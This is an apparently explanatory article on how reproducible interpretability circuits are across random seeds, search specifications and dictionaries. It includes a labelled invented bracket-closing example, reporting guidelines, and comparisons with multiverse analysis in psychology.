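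The heads that performed a role often changed during training. In Pythia-160M, head 6 in layer 4 began copying the right name in the IOI task after about 4 billion tokens and stopped at about 30 billion. Late in training, head 9 in layer 5 lost its role in completing sequences such as numbers and days, just as head 0 in layer 11 became better at it. The model's task performance stayed roughly constant.

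Tigges and colleagues tested whether the algorithm also stayed the same by measuring how much each step of the IOI circuit depended on the expected heads. They divided the effect of ablating those heads by the effect of ablating every component that could influence the step. The ratios were generally above 50%, and above 70% for the heads that write the answer. They did not drop suddenly when individual heads changed. The same steps appeared in larger models, though Pythia-160M lacked the duplicate-token heads that the others used.

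This is good evidence that a core defined by specific heads can shrink while the mechanism persists. It is weaker evidence about retraining, because successive checkpoints inherit their weights from the same starting point. The models of different sizes are separate networks, but comparing them doesn't show how much two networks of the same size would differ.

Trott later compared seeds directly, looking for heads that attend to the previous token in four sizes of Pythia, with nine seeds for each size. In every size, these heads appeared after roughly 1,000 training steps, or about 2 billion tokens. Their positions varied more than their timing, and in Pythia-14M they tended to form in either the third or the fourth layer, depending on the seed. Trott measured only where the heads attend, so whether they also perform the same function in each network remains open.

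### Small networks that solve one task differently

Researchers can compare whole algorithms in networks small enough to reverse-engineer. In *A Toy Model of Universality*, Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023) trained networks to combine elements of mathematical groups. One such task is modular addition, where 10 + 3 = 1 on a 12-hour clock. They concluded that every network turns its two inputs into matrices, multiplies them and reads the answer from the product. For modular addition, the matrices are rotations, and each network uses only a few rotation frequencies.

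The matrices a network used varied with the seed. One network might add angles at frequencies 3 and 17 and another at 8 and 25, so a core defined by frequency would be empty even though both networks add angles. Chughtai and colleagues call this weak universality, meaning that the general principle recurs but its implementation is somewhat arbitrary. They reject strong universality, the claim that the same features and circuits arise in every network.

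Later studies dispute the description of the algorithm. *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets* (2023) used the same setup and concluded that the networks instead rely on cosets, the equal-sized blocks into which a subgroup divides a group. It also failed to replicate some of the original evidence. *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (2024) points out that the original account left the network's nonlinear step unexplained, and describes further structure in the weights. The claim that all the networks share an algorithm therefore depends on whether that algorithm has been described correctly.

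Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, found two algorithms for modular addition. Both place the numbers on a circle. The Clock algorithm adds the two angles, while the Pizza algorithm averages the two points and works out which slice of the circle the average lies in. For inputs a and b, they give a possible answer c the following scores:

Clock: cos(w(a + b − c))

Pizza: |cos(w(a − b)/2)| × cos(w(a + b − c)),

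where w is 2π times a whole number, divided by the modulus. On a 12-hour face with w = 2π/12, both 4 + 4 and 1 + 7 equal 8. The Clock algorithm gives the right answer a score of 1 in both cases. The Pizza algorithm gives it 1 for 4 + 4 but 0 for 1 + 7, because 1 and 7 are opposite each other and their average is the centre of the circle. Networks that use it compensate by combining several circles.

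The algorithm a network learned depended on its architecture as well as its seed. Zhong and colleagues report that small changes to initialisation can lead to different algorithms, but their main comparison was between architectures. A network with ordinary attention used the Clock algorithm, while one with constant attention used the Pizza algorithm.

*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) argues that both are versions of a more abstract procedure, an approximate form of the Chinese remainder theorem, which identifies a number from its remainders. These networks can therefore use different algorithms at one level of description and the same algorithm at another, so a claim that a core recurs has to specify the level.

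### The dictionary has a seed too

Circuits made of learned features have another source of variation, because the features come from a dictionary, such as a sparse autoencoder, that is trained from its own random seed. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, varied only that seed and kept the language model, the training text and its order the same.

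One study paired the features of two dictionaries one to one, choosing the pairing that maximised average similarity. Each feature has one vector that detects it and another that writes it back into the network's activations. The study counted a feature as shared if both vectors matched it to the same partner, each with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. By this measure, two dictionaries of about 32,000 features for Pythia-160M shared 42% of them, and two of 131,000 features for Llama 3 8B shared 30%. With nine dictionaries for Pythia-160M, about 35% of the features in one had no counterpart in any of the others. Many of these unmatched features were easy to interpret.

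None of this variation comes from the language model. If each feature had an independent 42% chance of having a counterpart, both ends of an edge would have counterparts about 18% of the time (0.42²). A core of feature edges could then lose most of its edges even though the network never changed.

The features that matter most may be more likely to recur across seeds. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) found that stable features carry most of the information needed to reconstruct activations and predict text. Each unstable feature had little effect on its own, but the unstable features reflected low-dimensional subspaces that recurred across seeds. Different dictionaries divided the same subspace into different features, so comparing subspaces may reveal agreement that counting shared features would miss.

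To separate the effects of the model seed and the dictionary seed, researchers could train several language models and several dictionaries for each. The overlap between dictionaries for the same model shows how much variation the dictionary seed causes. If dictionaries for different models overlap about as much, retraining the model adds little further variation. To compare dictionaries across models, researchers have to match features by their activations on shared text, because the vectors of separately trained models have no common coordinate system.

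### What does recurrence show?

A core that recurs across seeds indicates what an architecture, a dataset and a task tend to produce, and we can be more confident of this when more networks are tested. If a role appears in all five retrained networks, it could still form in only 55% of training runs, at the 95% confidence level (0.55⁵ ≈ 0.05). If it appears in 50 out of 50, that lower bound rises to 94%. Bali and colleagues' sets of five GPT-2 small networks therefore support much weaker claims about what usually happens than the sets of 50 do.

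A component that helps predict text in general, such as a previous-token head, may form in every network, so its recurrence doesn't show that it matters for the task. To test that, researchers still have to ablate the matched component in each network.

A failure to recur also doesn't refute a claim about one network. The Clock algorithm requires a network to multiply its inputs, which a Pizza network doesn't do. Ablating the multiplication would still break the Clock network, so an account of that network that omitted it would be wrong. Trott distinguishes research that characterises an individual case from research that generalises to a population. Someone who wants to know how one deployed model reaches its answers is doing the first kind, and their account can be correct whatever other seeds would have produced.

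A mechanism can exist because of a random seed and still be intrinsic to the network that has it. Bali and colleagues therefore go too far when they warn that unless reported circuits are robust across networks, they risk being "stochastic artifacts" instead of accounts of "a model's intrinsic mechanisms".

If the core does not recur under another seed, the search may be the reason, because sampling noise alone can make circuits differ. Researchers therefore need to measure how much circuits vary within each network, using the same matching method they use between networks, before they attribute any difference to the training seed.

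Bali and colleagues' argument is stronger for claims about the subject matter. They warn against treating a circuit from a model trained on disease data as an account of the disease unless it recurs across seeds. A circuit that appears in only one of 50 networks is poor evidence about biology, since the other 49 fit the same data without it. But even if the circuit appears in all 50, it could still reflect a flaw in the data, such as a hospital's habit of ordering a particular test for patients it already suspects are ill. Retraining can't expose that flaw because every network learns from the same records.

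## What should a report of a core and its variability contain?

Readers can't judge a shared core from a list of its edges. They also need to know which searches the researcher ran, which results the researcher threw away, and whether the core works by itself. A useful order for this information is:

1. The claim, and the network and prompts it concerns.
2. Every specification tried, with a reason for each option. Options that change the question, such as the ablation, need separate cores.
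3. The number of discarded runs for each option.
4. The sizes of the remaining circuits.
5. The mean overlap between them, next to the overlap of random circuits of the same sizes.
6. The distribution of inclusion frequencies.
7. The strict core and the majority core.
8. How well each core does the task alone, and how well the network does without it, under at least two ablations.
9. The contingent edges, grouped as alternatives where tests support it.

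Discarded specifications matter because they can change what the collection represents. In Mahale's study, 78% of the specifications that used one metric yielded no circuit that met the size rule, compared with only 0.3% of those that used another. The second metric accounted for 52% of the results instead of the intended quarter.

Researchers should also explain how they broke ties between equal scores. Sheng and Fu (2026), in *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared*, studied small transformers trained to predict the next step of a proof. They compared the ten top-scoring attention heads in a network with all its weights and in one with 75% of its weights held at zero. The overlap was high when a fixed rule broke ties, and fell sharply when they broke ties at random. A fixed rule can create overlap between networks that share no important heads. For example, each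 network might have only four heads that score above zero, with none in common. If the software fills the other six places with the same low-numbered heads both times, the lists share six of 14 heads, an overlap of 0.43.

It is also worth checking whether the core is identical to one of the candidates, since a single search would then have been enough to find it. With nested thresholds, the core always matches the tightest pruning. *CIRCUS* used nine settings, some strict on nodes and loose on edges and others the reverse, and the core matched one of the prunings on only 8 of 50 prompts for Gemma-2-2B.

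### An invented example

In this invented example, a researcher studies how a network closes brackets. If a text opens with "(", the network should later produce ")" and not "]". The network has the same graph as GPT-2 small, with 32,491 edges. Each corrupted prompt differs from the clean one only in its opening bracket. The metric is the logit of the right closing bracket minus that of the wrong one. The researcher rescales scores so that the full network gets 1 and the corrupted run gets 0.

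The researcher uses ACDC and edge pruning because both select edges as a set. She runs each method on 15 samples of prompts from each of two templates, for a total of 60 runs, and adjusts the settings so that every circuit has 200 edges. She discards the ten circuits that recover less than 85% of the network's performance. Two of the ten came from ACDC and eight from edge pruning, with four from the first template and six from the second. The other 50 circuits contain the following edges.

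| Number of edges | Circuits that contain each edge | Inclusion frequency |
|---|---|---|
| 60 | All 50 | 1.00 |
| 70 | 40 | 0.80 |
| 40 (group A) | 30 | 0.60 |
| 40 (group B) | The other 20 | 0.40 |
| 440 | 5 | 0.10 |

Readers can check these figures against the circuit size. Fifty circuits of 200 edges contain 10,000 edges, counting repeats, and the rows of the table add up to the same total (60 × 50 + 70 × 40 + 40 × 30 + 40 × 20 + 440 × 5).

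Two circuits share about 129 edges on average, and their mean Jaccard overlap is about 0.48, compared with 0.003 for random circuits of this size. The strict core has 60 edges. The majority core has 170, because it also includes the 70 edges found in 40 circuits and the 40 edges of group A.

In real data, the boundary of a majority core can be much less clear. Méloux and colleagues found 42 edges in more than half of their 330 Greater-Than circuits, but at least eight others missed that cut-off by three circuits or fewer. A reader who saw only the 42 edges would not know how close the others came.

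The researcher then tests several sets of edges on new prompts, using two ablations. One patches in activations from the corrupted prompts, and the other patches in average activations over prompts with both kinds of bracket.

| Edges tested | Alone, patching | Alone, averages | Network without them, patching | Network without them, averages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict core (60) | 0.35 | 0.42 | 0.08 | 0.15 |
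| Majority core (170) | 0.88 | 0.90 | 0.05 | 0.11 |
| Strict core and group A (100) | 0.81 | 0.84 | 0.07 | 0.14 |
| Strict core and group B (100) | 0.80 | 0.82 | 0.07 | 0.14 |
| Group A (40) | – | – | 0.96 | 0.97 |
| Group B (40) | – | – | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| Groups A and B (80) | – | – | 0.30 | 0.36 |
| Random edges outside the core (60) | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.98 | 0.98 |

### When are contingent edges alternatives?

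Every circuit in the example contains either group A or group B, and none contains both. This suggests that the groups are alternatives, but the same pattern could appear if ACDC always found A and edge pruning always found B, or if each template used a different group. The researcher can check by counting. Group A appears in 17 of the 28 ACDC circuits and 13 of the 22 edge pruning circuits, and in 16 of the 26 circuits from one template and 14 of the 24 from the other. Neither the method nor the template explains which group a circuit contains.

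Ablation gives more direct evidence. *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (2025) describes circuits as combinations of three kinds of gate, which respond differently when a researcher removes their inputs.

| Gate | Remove A | Remove B | Remove both |
|---|---|---|---|
| AND (needs both) | Fails | Fails | Fails |
| OR (needs either) | Works | Works | Fails |
| ADDER (sums both) | Loses A's share | Loses B's share | Loses both shares |

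The example fits an OR gate. Removing A or B alone costs at most 0.04, while removing both costs 0.70 under patching.

Most discovery methods patch corrupted values into a clean run, which can miss interchangeable inputs. Researchers who want to find these alternatives should also run some searches that patch clean values into a corrupted run. *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* reports that this direction recovers OR and ADDER gates in full.

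### Which conclusions does the example support?

| Statement | Supported? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| All 50 accepted circuits contain these 60 edges. | Yes | This is a count. |
| The network relies on these 60 edges, taken together, to close brackets in the two templates. | Yes | Removing them leaves a score of 0.08 to 0.15, while removing 60 random edges leaves 0.98. |
| The network can lose group A or group B, but not both, without much harm. | Yes | The researcher removed each group alone and then both. |
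| The network closes brackets using only these 60 edges. | No | Alone, they score 0.35 to 0.42. |
| Every one of the 60 edges is necessary. | No | The researcher removed them only as a set. |
| Group A is the main route and group B is a backup. | No | The 30–20 split shows what the searches selected, not what the intact network uses. |
| An edge found in 40 circuits has an 80% chance of belonging to the mechanism. | No | The frequency applies only to this collection of searches. |
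| These edges are specific to brackets. | No | The researcher tested no other task. |
| Other networks close brackets in the same way. | No | The researcher studied one network. |

Since the clean and corrupted prompts differ only in the opening bracket, the researcher can say that the core carries information that depends on that bracket. Neither this nor any of the other supported statements describes an algorithm. To claim that one head finds the bracket and another copies its type, the researcher would have to study what those heads attend to and what they output.

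### Is a mean overlap of 0.8 a good threshold?

Méloux and colleagues propose calling a circuit stable only if the mean Jaccard overlap is above 0.8 across at least 100 bootstrap resamples of the prompts. They call this threshold tentative and say the field needs to discuss what it should be. In their own bootstrap results, only one of eight combinations of task and network passes. The one that passes is subject-verb agreement in GPT-2 small, where the circuit found on the original data was a single edge.

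An overlap of 0.8 is a demanding standard for larger circuits. If two circuits of k edges share s of them, their overlap is s/(2k − s), which equals 0.8 when s is about 0.89k. Two 200-edge circuits therefore have to share about 178 edges, and each can have only about 22 that the other lacks.

Very small circuits can have only a few overlap values. Two single-edge circuits have an overlap of 0 or 1, and two three-edge circuits have an overlap of 0, 0.2, 0.5 or 1. If two circuits of k edges differ by one edge, their overlap is (k − 1)/(k + 1), which is below 0.8 for any k under nine. Two eight-edge circuits must therefore be identical to reach 0.8, while two 200-edge circuits can differ by up to 22 edges.

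A high mean overlap can also hide a split between two different circuits. If 90 resamples return one 200-edge circuit and the other ten return a second 200-edge circuit that shares no edges with the first, the mean pairwise overlap is still 0.82. The result passes even though the strict core is empty. The distribution of inclusion frequencies would show the split, because 200 edges would have a frequency of 0.9 and another 200 a frequency of 0.1.

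Stable circuits can also be unfaithful. The Llama circuits for subject-verb agreement overlapped by 0.80 across new datasets but disagreed with the full network on 77% of prompts. The invented bracket circuits overlap by far less than 0.8 and still support useful conclusions. The 0.8 threshold is a reasonable prompt for closer inspection, but researchers shouldn't use it to accept or reject a circuit without also considering the sizes, frequencies and faithfulness scores.

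### Mahale's filing criterion

Mahale proposes a test for the written statement that an analyst derives from a circuit, and not for the circuit itself. If N specifications each produce a statement, and the most common statement comes from n of them, its share is

π* = n/N.

The statement passes at tolerance α if π* is at least 1 − α. At a tolerance of 20%, for example, at least 80% of the specifications must agree. The analyst must also declare the specifications in advance, cite a source for each option, publish the code that turns circuits into statements, and report how many runs each option lost.

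The test is meant for technical documentation under the EU AI Act. For high-risk AI systems, this documentation has to describe "the general logic of the AI system and of the algorithms". The Act also gives people affected by certain automated decisions a right to an explanation. The passages Mahale quotes don't mention circuits, so the test matters only if a company chooses to submit a circuit as evidence. Mahale argues that such evidence is worth little unless a second competent analyst would submit something compatible.

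In the study of indirect object identification, the most common statement, which placed the behaviour mainly in the early layers of GPT-2 small, had a share of 41.1%. The next most common, which placed it in the late layers, had 28.5%. The loosest tolerance considered required 80%, and even a simplified statement with only two possible versions reached 73%.

Passing would be weaker evidence of agreement than it seems. Even if 80% of specifications lead to the same statement, two analysts who each choose a specification at random will produce different statements 32 to 36% of the time. An analyst can also pass by making a vague statement, such as "the network uses several layers", which would be true of almost any circuit.

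A more basic objection is that the share depends on which specifications the analyst declares and how they are weighted, as Mahale's counts show. The collection includes 2,067 circuits with 10,000 edges each, nearly a third of the network, and all of them give the early-layer statement. Few researchers would call such a large subgraph a circuit. Without these circuits, the early-layer share falls to 19% and the late-layer statement becomes the most common, at 39%. The collection fails the test with or without them, but an analyst would draw opposite conclusions about where the behaviour takes place.

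The share also depends on whether the analyst counts failed runs. The 41.1% figure covers only the 7,561 specifications that yielded a circuit. Including the 8,279 that yielded none lowers it to 20%.

### What psychologists learned from multiverse analysis

Psychologists have faced the same problem with statistical results. *Increasing Transparency Through a Multiverse Analysis* (Steegen, Tuerlinckx and colleagues, 2016) proposes that researchers repeat an analysis on every reasonably processed version of a dataset, instead of reporting only one. It calls the collection of results a multiverse.

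*Specification Curve* (Simonsohn, Simmons and Nelson, 2015) presents a related method, specification-curve analysis. Researchers identify specifications that are justified, statistically valid and not redundant, plot the results from smallest to largest with the choices behind each one shown underneath, and test all the results jointly. One application examined the claim that hurricanes with feminine names kill more people. Across 1,728 specifications, the result depended on choices such as whether to remove outliers.

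Linde, Sun and Chan (2026), in *IPMAN*, describe a continuing dispute between researchers who treat the spread of results in such a collection as informative by itself and those who insist on interpreting each result together with the choices that produced it. Linde and colleagues favour the second approach. They warn that the most frequent result in a multiverse is no more likely to be correct than any other, because researchers construct the specifications rather than sampling them from a population. The same caution applies to Mahale's most common statement and to an edge's inclusion frequency.

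Poorly justified specifications can make a finding look less stable than it is. Linde and colleagues cite a study that ran 3.6 billion specifications and concluded that political science findings are not robust. A critic replied that many of these specifications violated the assumptions of regression, and that removing most of the unjustified ones made the estimates more stable. *A Traveler's Guide to the Multiverse* (Del Giudice and Gangestad, 2021) discusses when options are truly arbitrary and when one is better justified than the rest. For circuits, a citation shows only that someone has used an option before, which is a weak reason to give it the same weight as a better-justified one.

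An analyst could also make a finding look more stable by adding redundant specifications. If four of ten specifications support a statement, its share is 40%. Adding 20 near-copies of those four raises the share to 24 of 30, or 80%, which passes at a tolerance of 20%. *Crowdsourcing multiverse analyses* (2025) warns about this kind of selective addition and omission, and proposes a procedure for crowdsourcing the set of analyses as a remedy.

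*Towards a Geometric Characterization of Multiverse Analysis* (2026) points out that the specifications in one multiverse also need to estimate the same quantity. A fairer version of the filing criterion would therefore calculate a share for each question, remove near-duplicate specifications, and show how the share changes under other reasonable weights, though it would still measure agreement rather than correctness.

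### Proposals for auditing interpretability

*Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (Lan, Oozeer and colleagues, 2026) calls for a wider system of checks. Its main example is the dispute over how small networks combine the elements of mathematical groups. According to the paper, the two conflicting accounts were both partly correct but hard to compare because their methods differed.

Lan and colleagues propose a public platform where researchers would post replications, negative results and criticisms, and turn the lessons into guidelines that anyone could challenge. Their early examples include running a method on a null baseline and using several prompt distributions. They cite a precedent from biology, a standard for the minimum information researchers must report about microarray experiments, which measure gene activity. They stress that passing a checklist doesn't prove a study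 correct. The platform depends on active users, whom they have yet to recruit.

In *Position*, Lin and Liu (2026) make a narrower proposal that researchers could adopt immediately. Anyone who makes a causal claim about a network would state the assumptions that connect the experiment to the claim, test at least one, and explain how the conclusion would change if an assumption failed. Lin and Liu audited ten papers and found none with a section devoted to such assumptions. A second audit of 30 papers also found none, but this is weak evidence because the coders saw only titles, abstracts and publication details, not the main text, where such a section would appear.

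According to Lin and Liu, activation patching assumes that the intervention doesn't activate a dormant parallel route. In the bracket example, group B could be such a route, like the backup heads in the IOI task. The researcher should therefore state that the score of 0.80 for the strict core and group B shows only what group B can do after the ablation.
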